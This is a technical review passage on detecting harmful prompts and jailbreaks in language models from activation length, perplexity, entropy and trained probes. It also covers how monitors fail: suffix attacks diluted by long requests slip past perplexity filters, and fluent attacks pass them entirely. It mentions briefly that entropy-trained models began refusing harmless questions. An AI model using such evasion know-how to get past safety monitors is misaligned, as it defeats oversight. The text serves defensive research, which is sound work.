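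Even that difference could come from how the experimenter averaged the vectors. The code took the mean over all tokens in a prompt, including the first, whose massive activations can make the average depend on prompt length. Suppose the first token's vector has a norm of 2,600, points the same way in every prompt and outweighs all the others. The averages for a ten-token and a twelve-token prompt are then a distance of about 43 apart, with a cosine similarity of 1. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) studied these activations in nine Pythia models and notes that they can stay nearly constant across inputs, as this example assumes.

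The variance was also 2.3 times as high for the safe prompts (0.62) as for the harmful ones (0.27). The experimenter suggested that harmful prompts converge on a "refusal region". However, Pythia-1.4B had no refusal training, and prompts with more varied lengths would also look more dispersed under this kind of averaging.

A raw distance is also hard to interpret without knowing the typical length, or norm, of the model's activation vectors. At each of the five layers that *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) measured, Llama's activation vectors were much shorter on average than those of GPT-J and Pythia, by a factor of between 4.8 and 20.1, so a distance of 42 could be small for one model and large for another.

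A large distance between averages does not mean that individual prompts are easy to tell apart, because the prompts may vary most along the line that joins the averages. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found this when comparing questions that a model refused with questions it answered wrongly. The difference between the two averages had 96% of its length in the plane where activations varied most. The direction that a trained probe used to separate individual questions had 47% of its length in that plane, and its cosine with the difference between averages was 0.46.

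### How much length reveals on its own

The clearest way to test whether the length of activation vectors distinguishes kinds of text is to train a classifier on length alone. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) did this for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment in seven models. They trained one linear probe on the original vectors, a second on the same vectors rescaled to length 1, and a third on the lengths alone. The table gives their results for toxicity in online comments and the variation in vector length on ordinary text, which they measured three-quarters of the way through each model as the standard deviation divided by the mean.

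| Model | Accuracy, original vectors | Accuracy, unit length | Accuracy, length only | Length variation, last prompt token | Length variation, all prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 78.6% | 78.4% | 48.1% | 6.0% | 365.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 76.1% | 76.5% | 54.6% | 7.7% | 220.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 80.6% | 80.2% | 52.9% | 7.2% | 478.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.0% | 84.0% | 56.8% | 8.8% | 126.1% |
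| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 84.0% | 83.9% | 53.1% | 8.0% | 140.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 65.9% | 65.0% | 46.6% | 52.7% | 99.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 83.9% | 84.5% | 47.1% | 8.8% | 149.6% |

Removing vector length changed probe accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points across all 28 combinations of model and dataset. Probes given only the length scored between 45% and 58%, close to chance. This held even in Gemma, where vector length varies far more than in the other models, so large variation in length doesn't mean that length encodes the concept.

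These results are strong evidence about toxicity but weaker evidence about harmful requests, because an abusive comment may not ask for anything and a dangerous request can be polite. A linear probe on vector length also uses a single cut-off, so it would miss a class whose vectors were mostly either unusually short or unusually long.

How easily a difference in activation length can be detected depends on the token and the model. At the last prompt token of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the typical spread in length is 8% of the mean. If harmful prompts had vectors 10% longer with the same spread, Cohen's $d$ would be about 1.25 and AUROC about 0.81. In Gemma-2-9B-it, the same 10% gap would give a $d$ of about 0.19 and an AUROC of 0.55. Pooling all prompt tokens in the Llama model would reduce $d$ to about 0.07, mainly because the first token's length differs so much from the rest. Using only the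 last token makes a real difference easier to detect, but it also makes a difference caused by wording easier to detect.

Aparin and Gaintseva also tested what length does when a researcher steers a model. They turned each vector toward a concept direction $s$ and scaled its length separately:

$$y = \beta\, r\left(\gamma s + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,v\right)$$

Here $r$ is the original length, $v$ is the part of the original direction at right angles to $s$, rescaled to length 1, and $\gamma$ is the cosine between the steered vector and $s$. Changing $\beta$ changes only the length. With strong steering ($\gamma = 0.7$), perplexity rose to 152 times its normal value when the researchers kept the original length, but only 84 times when they made the vector 20% longer. The effect on the concept, such as how positive the output was, varied by at most 2.5 percentage points across the lengths they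 tried.

With weak steering ($\gamma = 0.1$), length barely affected perplexity. The researchers suggest that a longer vector leaves more room for information unrelated to the concept. Another possible reason is that later blocks' updates change a longer vector's direction less. In either case, length affected how well the model functioned but had little effect on which concept it expressed.

### Detectors based on distance and drift

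Many detectors of harmful prompts measure how far an activation lies from some reference. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) says that earlier methods typically apply Euclidean distance or trained classifiers at one or a few layers. Neither approach measures the activation vector's length separately from its direction.

In *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) compared Euclidean distance with a measure that discards length. His detector, LatentBiopsy, takes the last-token activations of 200 ordinary prompts and finds the direction $c$ along which they vary most. It then scores a new prompt by how unusual its angle to $c$ is:

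$$\theta = \arccos\left(\frac{h \cdot c}{\|h\|}\right)$$

On six variants of two small Qwen models, the detector separated harmful prompts from ordinary ones with AUROCs of 0.937 to 0.964.

The Euclidean baseline measured each activation's distance from the average ordinary activation. It nearly matched the angle in two variants of Qwen2.5-0.5B but did not beat it. Harmful prompts were further from the ordinary average at some layers and closer at others, so a monitor that treated greater distance as greater danger would rank prompts in the wrong order at some layers. Cosine similarity to the ordinary average, which like the angle ignores the activation's length, came within 0.05 of the main detector's AUROC in all six variants and slightly exceeded it in two.

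These high scores may partly reflect the form of the prompts. Angles varied much less among harmful prompts than among ordinary ones, with standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.05 radians against 0.18 to 0.27. Llorente-Saguer suspects this is because the prompts in AdvBench, his harmful dataset, share a narrow sentence template and so produce nearly identical last-token activations. The same explanation might apply to the tight harmful cluster in Pythia-1.4B. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reduces this risk by stripping final punctuation from every prompt and testing on additional datasets.

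Other detectors track changes in activations. *Get my drift?* (2024) looks for instructions hidden in a document by measuring how much the document changes the model's activations. Instructions at the end of the document produced larger changes than instructions elsewhere, so the size of the change depends on position as well as content. *TrajGuard* (2026) tracks activations token by token while the model writes its reply and compares them with benign and harmful regions, each defined by the average of its activations and their spread in different directions. Unlike plain Euclidean distance, this comparison gives less weight to differences along directions in which activations normally vary a lot.

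The detector in *Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* finds a prompt's nearest neighbours among a set of benign examples and tracks how their ranking changes from layer to layer, without using absolute distance. The study reports that jailbreak and benign prompts become effectively inseparable at any single layer when attackers adapt to the detector. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) uses activation values only at places where those for harmful and benign prompts overlap little, and standardises them before combining the highest ones. Its score can therefore rise on harmful prompts even if the length of the whole vector doesn't change.

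### Other reasons for large activations

A text's language and typography also affect the size of activation values. Another informal forum experiment used sentences that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote on ten subjects with twelve attributes, such as being in Spanish or in capitals. The experimenter ran them through three GPT-2 and three Pythia models and recorded the values in the residual stream, ignoring which coordinate each value came from. They estimated how often values of each size occurred for each combination of subject and attribute, then checked which combination best fitted the values from a new sentence.

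Japanese was very easy to identify, and Spanish and capitals were moderately easy. Subjects were harder, with many F1 scores between 0.2 and 0.35. Using only a few dozen extreme values per layer improved the average F1 by 0.03 for subjects and 0.06 for attributes in four models, but it failed almost completely in the two smallest Pythia models. The experiment included no harmful prompts, and all the sentences came from one model, but it suggests that activation size can reflect the form of a text. This matters for jailbreak prompts because they often have unusual formatting or switch languages.

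Reasoning may also make vectors longer. Zhang and colleagues, who found that longer vectors in late layers go with higher output entropy, also compared Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B answering the same questions directly and with step-by-step reasoning. Vectors were longer with reasoning, and the gap widened in later layers. Words that direct an argument, such as "if" and "but", had especially long vectors in late layers. Because the two kinds of answer contain different words, the comparison does not separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of wording.

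The researchers also reported much larger norms on the difficult benchmarks AIME and GPQA than on MMLU-Pro, a more general test. These figures are totals over each response, so they increase with the number of tokens even if the average vector stays the same length. The researchers caution that the norm is related to both difficulty and subject matter, and is not a complete measure of reasoning.

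If a harmful chemistry question produced longer activation vectors than a harmless question about holiday plans, the difference might come from difficulty rather than harm. Comparing the harmful question with an equally difficult harmless chemistry question would test this.

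## How predictable harmful prompts, attacks and refusals are

Unusual wording might lengthen activation vectors, but it can explain a difference in length between harmful and harmless prompts only if the two sets differ in predictability. Plain harmful requests are about as predictable as ordinary prompts, and so are many jailbreak prompts in fluent prose, but machine-generated gibberish is far less predictable. Refusals tend to be more predictable than harmful answers, but aren't always more predictable than ordinary answers.

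### Plain requests, gibberish and fluent attacks

*Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025) reports perplexities for plain harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset and for two kinds of attack on Llama 2. One uses a machine-optimised suffix, a nonsense string that a search program selects to make refusal less likely. The other uses fluent text. The last column of the table gives the logarithm of the perplexity, which is the average surprisal.

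| Kind of prompt | Perplexity | Average surprisal per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 5.6 to 320 | 1.7 to 5.8 |
| Fluent attack | 12 to 270 | 2.5 to 5.6 |
| Attack with a machine-optimised suffix | mostly above 6,000 | mostly above 8.7 |

The perplexities of the fluent attacks fall within the range for plain requests, although a range doesn't show where most of the prompts lie. The suffix attacks are far outside that range. The model gave the tokens of even the least predictable plain request about 19 times as much probability, on a geometric average, as it gave the tokens of a prompt with a perplexity of 6,000.

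These figures include no harmless prompts, but *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) finds similar perplexities for the harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a set of fluent attacks, and ordinary prompts from the UltraChat and Dolly datasets. Overall perplexity would therefore be an unlikely explanation for the researcher's 10% gap in vector length if the prompts were plain requests like these, but an obvious one if they included machine-optimised suffixes. Small sets of harmful and harmless prompts could still differ in perplexity by chance, since it varies almost sixtyfold within AdvBench alone.

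### Perplexity filters

One early defence was to filter prompts by perplexity, because gibberish has high perplexity. In 2023, Alon and Kamfonas measured the perplexity of prompts with GPT-2 and found that it was extremely high for machine-optimised suffixes. *Broken-Token* (2025) describes two filters that Jain and colleagues proposed the same year. One compares the perplexity of the whole prompt with a threshold. The other checks successive chunks of the prompt, so it can catch a short stretch of gibberish inside an ordinary message.

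Checking chunks helps because a long request dilutes the suffix. If a request of $t_r$ tokens precedes a suffix of $t_s$ tokens, and the request doesn't much change how predictable the suffix is, then

$$\log \mathrm{PPL} \approx \frac{t_r \log \mathrm{PPL}_r + t_s \log \mathrm{PPL}_s}{t_r + t_s}$$

Suppose the request has a perplexity of 50 and a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 6,000. The whole prompt has a perplexity of about 548 if the request is 20 tokens long, but only about 63 if the request is 400 tokens long, well within the range of the plain requests above.

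An informal forum experiment reproduced the 2023 measurements and found that this formula accounts for much of the relation between length and perplexity in suffix attacks. At nearly 1,000 tokens, prompts with a real suffix were hard to distinguish from prompts with a placeholder of twenty exclamation marks. Short prompts with the placeholder had low perplexity because a repeated symbol is easy to predict.

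Perplexity filters are poor at detecting fluent attacks. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested one on 3,000 records of fluent attacks at five thresholds, and the perplexity check flagged none of them. All 346 successful jailbreaks among those records passed the filter. A separate rule based on token ratios blocked another 803 records. The filter's inventors had already acknowledged that it fails on human-written attacks.

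### Surprisal minus entropy

High surprisal alone doesn't distinguish gibberish from a passage in which many continuations are plausible. The forum experiment therefore subtracted the entropy of the model's prediction from the surprisal of the token that came, and divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size $|V|$:

$$S_2 = \frac{s_t - H_t}{\log |V|}$$

The numerator is the excess surprisal that Asvin G. and Lindsey traced in Llama's activations. If the model's probabilities are accurate, surprisal equals entropy on average, so ordinary text should score near 0. In GPT-2, $\log|V|$ is about 10.8 nats, so a rare name with a surprisal of 7 nats scores 0.05 if the entropy at that point is 6.5 nats. A nonsense token with a surprisal of 10 nats scores 0.65 if the entropy is 3 nats.

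The experiment found this pattern in real prompts, where ordinary text scored around 0 and tokens in a machine-optimised suffix often scored between 0.5 and 1. These suffix tokens were very surprising even where GPT-2 was fairly confident about what would come next. The experimenter did not measure how many attacks a filter based on this score would catch, or how many ordinary prompts it would flag.

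For comparisons of activation size, the gap between the two quantities means that entropy can't stand in for surprisal when the prompts contain gibberish.

### Uncertainty in replies to jailbreaks

Fluent attacks may look ordinary as text and still make the model's reply less certain. Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, built a detector on this idea. The model writes ten tokens, always choosing the most likely one. A keyword search checks these for a stock refusal, which would mean that the attack had failed. The detector then computes a score called TokenSAR, a weighted average of the tokens' surprisals:

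$$\mathrm{TokenSAR} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\frac{R_i}{\sum_j R_j}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the reply, and the weight $R_i$ measures how much the sentence's meaning changes when token $i$ is missing. A second program estimates this change by comparing the sentence's average word vector with and without the token. A word such as "the" usually gets a low weight.

The score, which the researchers call an entropy measure, uses only the probability of the chosen token. Because that token is always the most likely one, its surprisal can't exceed the entropy and may be far below it. If a model gives "Yes" and "No" a probability of 0.5 each, the surprisal and the entropy are both 0.69 nats. If it gives "Yes" 0.5 and spreads the rest evenly over 100 other tokens, the surprisal of "Yes" is still 0.69 nats, but the entropy is 3.0 nats.

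Rubenbauer and colleagues scored eight models' replies to 50 harmless prompts, 50 plain harmful requests and 50 jailbreak prompts. The scores in the table are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the values.

| Model | Score, harmless | Score, plain harmful | Score, jailbreak | Plain harmful answered | Jailbreaks answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0% | 94% |
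| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.22 | 6% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0% | 94% |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 62% | 100% |
| Vicuna 13B v1.5 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 86% | 96% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 94% | 100% |

In six of the eight models, replies to jailbreaks scored several times higher than replies to harmless prompts. Falcon3 refused every jailbreak, and its replies scored low. Vicuna answered nearly all of them, and its replies still scored slightly lower than its replies to harmless prompts. However, the keyword search is unreliable for Vicuna and Mistral because they lack a standard refusal phrase.

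The high scores may come more from the attack's format than from harm. For each model, the jailbreak prompts put different harmful requests into the same wrapper, which included a persona and distorted or inserted text. In the DeepSeek model, the lower and upper quartiles of the jailbreak scores were both 0.81, so at least half of the replies had almost the same score and perhaps the same opening words. The study didn't test harmless requests in the wrapper, so it didn't measure how much of the uncertainty the wrapper causes by itself.

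When used as a detector, the method flags a reply if its score exceeds the 75th percentile of the harmless scores, so it flags about a quarter of the harmless prompts used to set the threshold. For Llama 3 8B, it detected every jailbreak, with a precision of 0.72 and an F1 of 0.84. For Llama 2, the method and a simpler baseline without the importance weights both had an F1 of 0.84. In a larger test with 200 prompts of each kind, F1 on jailbreaks ranged from 0.35 for Falcon3 to 0.82 for Llama 3.1.

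The threshold also depends heavily on which harmless prompts the researchers use. When they scored Llama 3 8B on 2,000 prompts from another dataset, the average for harmless prompts rose from 0.15 to 0.24. The original threshold was 0.21, so it would probably have flagged more than half of the new harmless prompts.

### Entropy trends inside the prompt

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, measured entropy while a model processes the prompt, before it replies. Their hypothesis was that jailbreak prompts change how entropy moves from one token to the next, even if its average stays the same. They used the logit lens, which applies the output matrix to a middle layer's vector as if that layer were the last:

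$$p_t^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,h_t^{(\ell)}\right)$$

*Entropy-Lens* (2025) credits this technique to nostalgebraist (2020). A later version, the tuned lens, trains a small correction for each layer, because a middle layer's vectors may not be in the form that the output matrix was trained on.

The researchers calculated the entropy of this distribution at every token of a prompt, at eight evenly spaced layers. They then reduced each series of entropies to single numbers. Some were static, such as the mean and maximum, and others described the trend. One of these was Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of positions:

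$$\tau = \frac{(\text{pairs that rise}) - (\text{pairs that fall})}{\text{all pairs}}$$

For the series 6, 5, 5.5, 4, 3, nine of the ten pairs fall and one rises, so $\tau$ is −0.8. Monotonicity, another trend measure, is defined in the main text as the share of steps between neighbouring tokens on which entropy moves in a chosen direction. Three of the four steps in the example go down, so downward monotonicity is 0.75. The researchers chose one direction per model from the data. Harmful prompts were associated with falling entropy in Llama and Qwen, but with rising entropy in Gemma.

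Pairing three harmful datasets with two harmless ones gave six comparisons per model. JailbreakBench's benign prompts served as a separate, harder test because they resemble harmful requests in topic and wording. The table gives the AUROC for monotonicity at about 69% of each model's depth. The three values marked "about" are derived from the published averages.

| Harmless set | Harmful set | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7b |
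|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | AdvBench | 0.971 | 0.939 | 0.741 |
| UltraChat | HarmBench | 0.956 | 0.928 | 0.725 |
| UltraChat | StrongREJECT | 0.790 | 0.797 | 0.704 |
| WildJailbreak benign | AdvBench | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.803 |
| WildJailbreak benign | HarmBench | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.780 |
| WildJailbreak benign | StrongREJECT | 0.936 | 0.981 | 0.801 |
| *Average of these six* | | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
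| JailbreakBench benign | AdvBench | about 0.53 | about 0.55 | about 0.47 |
| JailbreakBench benign | HarmBench | 0.420 | 0.364 | 0.447 |
| JailbreakBench benign | StrongREJECT | 0.090 | 0.123 | 0.391 |
| *Average of these three* | | 0.348 | 0.347 | 0.436 |

Kendall's tau was less accurate in Llama and Qwen but more consistent, averaging 0.798, 0.752 and 0.796 over the six main pairs. It also failed on the hard benign prompts, where it averaged 0.351, 0.417 and 0.320.

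Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the measure responds to a prompt's structure rather than to harmful meaning, and they attribute its failure to overlap between the hard benign prompts and the harmful ones. Overlap is consistent with the AdvBench comparisons, where the AUROC is near 0.5, but not with the AUROC of 0.090 for StrongREJECT in Llama. In that comparison, a hard benign prompt scored as more "harmful" than a StrongREJECT prompt 91% of the time, so the measure separates the two sets well but in the reverse order. Averaging the three comparisons hides this strong separation because the mean of 0.348 looks like a weak result.

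The study also provides little evidence about jailbreaks. Most of its harmful prompts are plain requests without a jailbreak wrapper, and the researchers did not check whether any prompt obtained a harmful answer. The Llama and Gemma checkpoints are base models, so refusal training can't explain the separation in those two.

### Could prompt length explain the entropy trends?

Prompt length could account for much of the pattern, and the way the study calculated monotonicity makes this more likely. A glossary in its appendix defines monotonicity as the share of all movement in entropy that is upward, whereas the main text defines it by counting steps. At least one published value fits only the glossary's definition. A harmless request for an email asking for login details scored 0.297, and its tau of −0.673 implies 11 entropy values and therefore 10 steps, for which the main text's definition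 could give only multiples of 0.1.

Under the glossary's definition, let $\Delta$ be the last entropy minus the first, and let $V$ be the sum of the sizes of all the steps. Then

$$\text{upward share} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\Delta}{2V}$$

Suppose entropy falls by 4 nats over every prompt, and the average step is 1 nat up or down. A prompt with 10 steps has an upward share of 0.30, but a prompt with 100 steps has a share of 0.48. A classifier based on low upward shares would select short prompts, regardless of their content.

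AdvBench and JailbreakBench both consist mainly of single short instructions, which would explain why their scores are similar even though only one is harmful. The researchers acknowledge that prompt length affects entropy, and they left comparisons with length and perplexity baselines for future work. Without those comparisons, the AUROC of 0.941 can't count as evidence that models represent harmful intent through entropy.

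The results for other layers and measures are also consistent with a difference in the text. In Llama, monotonicity already had an average AUROC of 0.931 at 12% of the model's depth, so the separation doesn't depend on processing in the middle layers. At the first layer, the highest entropy in the prompt gave 0.930. A longer prompt has more chances to contain a high value, so this static measure may also reflect length. In Gemma, the same measure gave 0.842 at the main layer, better than monotonicity or tau. The researchers' claim that static measures carry little information therefore holds only for some of them.

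Another problem is that the logit-lens formula applies the output matrix directly to $h$, without the model's final normalisation. If the code follows the formula as written, doubling the length of a vector doubles its logits. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 have an entropy of 0.44 nats, and doubling them to 8, 4 and 0 lowers it to 0.09 nats. A fall in measured entropy across a prompt could then come entirely from an increase in vector length. The prediction at the first token could appear almost certain for the same reason, because that token has massive activations.

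Normalising would prevent this, and readers can easily check whether the study does it, because the code is public. Without normalising, the measured entropy would partly reflect activation size, so the two would be correlated by construction.

### How predictable refusals are

Refusals often repeat a few stock phrases. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, measured this in the replies that developers use for safety training. They counted how often each token occurs in a whole dataset and calculated the entropy of those frequencies:

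$$H_1 = -\sum_x f(x) \log f(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the fraction of tokens in the dataset that are $x$. The reported values are about 9.18 for safety data and 12.05 for general instruction data. If these are in bits, they correspond to choosing evenly among about 580 and 4,200 tokens, respectively.

The figure of 9.18 is for only one of the three safety datasets, WildJailbreak. The other two had values of 10.05 and 11.11, so the average is 10.11. The safety replies also repeated pairs of neighbouring tokens more often. Distinct pairs made up between 4.8% and 15.2% of all pairs in the three datasets, compared with 20.5% in the general data.

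This entropy measures how varied a dataset's vocabulary is, not how uncertain a model is at any particular token. Suppose one text repeats the words "red, green, blue, white" in that order, and another draws the same four words at random. Both have a dataset entropy of 2 bits. A model that has learned the fixed order predicts each next word with an entropy close to 0, while the best possible prediction for the random text still has an entropy of 2 bits. A low dataset entropy for refusals therefore suggests, but doesn't show, that a model will predict them with low entropy.

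Liu and colleagues also measured how well models predict these replies. In models from the Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B family, safety replies had lower average perplexity than general ones, but their perplexity varied more, with a longer tail of high values, so most refusals were easy to predict and some were much harder.

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, measured token entropy in four chat models' replies to 1,000 jailbreak attempts. They averaged it over each reply and compared safe refusals with harmful answers.

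| Model | Mean entropy, refusals | Mean entropy, harmful answers | Size of Cohen's $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 1.161 | 1.015 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.668 | 1.158 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.911 | 1.413 | 0.938 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.651 | 1.016 | 0.828 |

If entropy in both sets followed bell curves of equal width, a harmful reply would have higher entropy than a reply from the other set about 76% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B and 66% in Llama-3.2-3B. Refusals had low entropy from start to finish. Within replies, words that point out a risk had the lowest entropy, and words that signal willingness to help had the highest.

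The researchers interpret the gap as a sign that models "know" when to refuse. They also give a simpler explanation, that safety training makes models practise a small set of refusals many times. Either would produce confident refusals, and the measurements don't distinguish between them.

A training experiment confirms that confidence and refusal are linked. Shen and colleagues rewarded Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for low-entropy replies, without indicating which replies were safe, and the share of jailbreaks it resisted rose from 84.3% to 99.1%. Rewarding high entropy lowered the share to 72.1%, and random rewards left it almost unchanged at 85.2%. As low-entropy training continued, models sometimes began to refuse harmless questions too. This would be expected if the reward favoured refusals because they were familiar replies, whether or not the request was harmful.

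Because the study includes no ordinary answers, it can't show whether refusals are unusually certain or harmful answers unusually uncertain. The TokenSAR scores partly answer this for the first ten tokens. Five of the eight models refused all or nearly all of the plain harmful requests, so their scores on those requests essentially measure refusals. Refusals were much more predictable than harmless answers in Llama 2 (0.01 against 0.14) and Falcon3 (0.02 against 0.21), and slightly more predictable in Llama 3 (0.12 against 0.15). They were less predictable in Llama 3.1 (0.23 against 0.16) and Llama 3.2 (0.19 against 0.15), so researchers can't assume that refusals always have lower entropy.

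The wording of refusals in training data appears to be one reason for such differences. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned base models on the same harmful requests with different replies. In one version, each reply began with a stock refusal and then explained the reason, while in another it gave only the explanation. Llama-3.1-8B had lower entropy at the first token of its reply when trained with the stock refusals, both for harmful requests and for harmless ones that resemble them.

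The model trained with stock refusals and the model trained on explanations alone each complied with 2% of AdvBench requests. On harmless prompts from the XSTest dataset that resemble harmful ones, the first complied with 39% and the second with 71%. Two models that comply equally rarely with plain harmful requests can therefore differ in first-token entropy, because one has learned a fixed opening for its refusals.

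## Trained probes that read harmful intent from activations

Vector length, perplexity and entropy are single-number measures that the researcher chooses in advance. A trained probe instead learns from labelled examples which direction in activation space best separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Probes separate the two far better than perplexity does on plain requests, but they are much less reliable on jailbreaks. A probe that detects harmful requests also may not predict which ones the model will refuse.

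### From two averages to a probe

The simplest method, difference in means, requires only averages. A researcher averages the activation vectors of the harmful prompts to get $\mu_H$ and those of the harmless prompts to get $\mu_B$. The direction $w$ points from the harmless average to the harmful one, and a new prompt's score $s$ is how far its vector $h$ extends along $w$:

$$w = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_B}{\|\mu_H - \mu_B\|}, \qquad s(h) = w \cdot h$$

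Suppose activation vectors have only two coordinates, and the averages are (6, 8) for harmful prompts and (8, 6) for harmless ones. Both averages have length 10, so length can't distinguish them, but they point 16 degrees apart. The direction $w$ is about (−0.71, 0.71). The harmful average scores 1.41 and the harmless one −1.41, so a threshold of 0 separates them.

The same method would also detect a difference in length alone. If the harmful average were (8.8, 6.6), it would point the same way as the harmless average, (8, 6), but be 10% longer. Then $w$ would be (0.8, 0.6), and the two averages would score 11 and 10. A successful difference-in-means probe therefore doesn't show that harm changes the direction of activations. To show that, a researcher has to rescale the vectors to equal length or score them by angle.

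The term "linear probe" usually means a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the coordinates into a probability:

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to fit the labels, so the probe can learn to ignore directions in which prompts vary for other reasons. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) makes a similar correction with the formula $w \propto S^{-1}(\mu_H - \mu_B)$, where the matrix $S$ describes the spread within the two classes. If the class averages differ by the same amount along two uncorrelated coordinates, but the first has ten times the within-class variance, LDA gives the first a tenth of the second's weight.

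### Twelve small models

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, also by Llorente-Saguer, tested such directions in 12 models. He took one small model from each of four families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3) in three versions: the base model, the instruction-tuned model, and a variant whose refusal behaviour other developers had removed. For each model, he fitted a direction on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. He then tested it on 670 harmful and 750 harmless prompts, including prompts from three datasets he had not used for fitting, one of which was the hard benign set XSTest.

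The first three rows of the table are averages over the 12 models, and the last two are ranges. The last column gives the share of harmful prompts detected when the threshold is set so that 1% of harmless prompts trigger a false alarm.

| Score | AUROC | Detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Direction optimised for AUROC | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Difference in means | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| Angle to a trained direction, ignoring length | 0.962 | 60.7% |
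| Perplexity of the prompt | 0.515 to 0.667 | 0% to 0.4% |
| One random direction | 0.542 to 0.741 | 1.0% to 7.8% |

The best direction had an AUROC of 0.982 but still missed a fifth of harmful prompts at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless ones. The top two methods differ by only 0.007 in AUROC but by 9 percentage points in detection at this threshold. If 100 of every 100,000 requests were harmful, the best direction would catch about 80 of them and flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so about 7% of flagged requests would be harmful. The detection figures are less precise than the AUROCs because 1% of the 750 harmless prompts is only seven or eight prompts.

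The angle-based score shows that a probe can detect these prompts without using vector length. Similarly, Aparin and Gaintseva found that rescaling vectors to length 1 barely changed the accuracy of toxicity probes.

However, prompt length could still contribute. For the main tests, Llorente-Saguer built each vector by taking each coordinate's maximum across the prompt's tokens. Adding a token at the end can raise these maxima but never lower them, so the vectors carry some information about prompt length. This may help explain why even a random direction reached an AUROC of 0.741 in one model.

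### What the perplexity baseline rules out

The perplexity baseline scored each prompt by its average surprisal under the model being probed. Its AUROC never exceeded 0.667, and all the scores that needed no harmful examples, including perplexity, stayed below 0.78 on every model. These figures slightly overstate the baselines' performance because Llorente-Saguer reversed a score's sign whenever its AUROC fell below 0.5. A random direction outperformed perplexity on eight of the 12 models.

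This rules out the simplest objection, that the probe only measures how predictable a prompt is on average, but predictability could still affect the probe in other ways. For example, the probe could respond to a single unexpected word in a prompt whose overall perplexity is ordinary. The baseline also doesn't measure token entropy.

The baseline also does not show how the probe would perform on harmful and harmless prompts of equal perplexity. In the Qwen2.5 variant without refusals, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.667, so the two sets differed in predictability. This AUROC corresponds to a Cohen's $d$ of about 0.6 if both sets are normally distributed with equal variance. The difference could explain part of the probe's success in that model, even though perplexity is a poor detector by itself.

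The test prompts were also plain, cleanly formatted English, so the baseline gives no information about jailbreaks with machine-optimised suffixes, which have far higher perplexity.

### Does the signal depend on refusal?

The probe performed almost as well on the variants that no longer refuse, which suggests that it doesn't only detect an approaching refusal. The study reports that AUROC changed by at most 0.003, but its results for individual models show changes of up to 0.007. The probe also scored between 0.970 and 0.987 on the base models, which had no instruction tuning.

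So the separation doesn't require refusal behaviour, which supports Zhao and colleagues' view that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. But it doesn't show that the probe detects harm itself, because removing refusals would not remove differences in topic or vocabulary.

### Why there is no single harm direction

Llorente-Saguer extracted activations from the four instruction-tuned models in two ways and compared the resulting directions. One method used the highest value of each coordinate across the prompt's tokens, and the other used the vector at the last token before the reply. Directions from both methods detected harmful prompts almost perfectly, but they were 73 degrees apart on average.

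Earlier work used the last-token direction as a refusal direction, so the large angle fits the idea that recognition and refusal are distinct. The angle could also come from the extraction methods, because a vector of maxima can take each coordinate from a different token and need not resemble the activation at any real position. The two directions are still somewhat aligned, with a cosine of about 0.3. A random direction was typically about 88 degrees from the difference in means, a cosine of about 0.03.

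He also removed the last-token direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. Detection from the last token fell by 0.19 to 0.40 in AUROC, but detection from the maxima changed by at most 0.02. The second result is more informative, because the first would be expected however the model represents harm. Removing the difference between two averages makes them equal, which leaves any new linear score little to separate.

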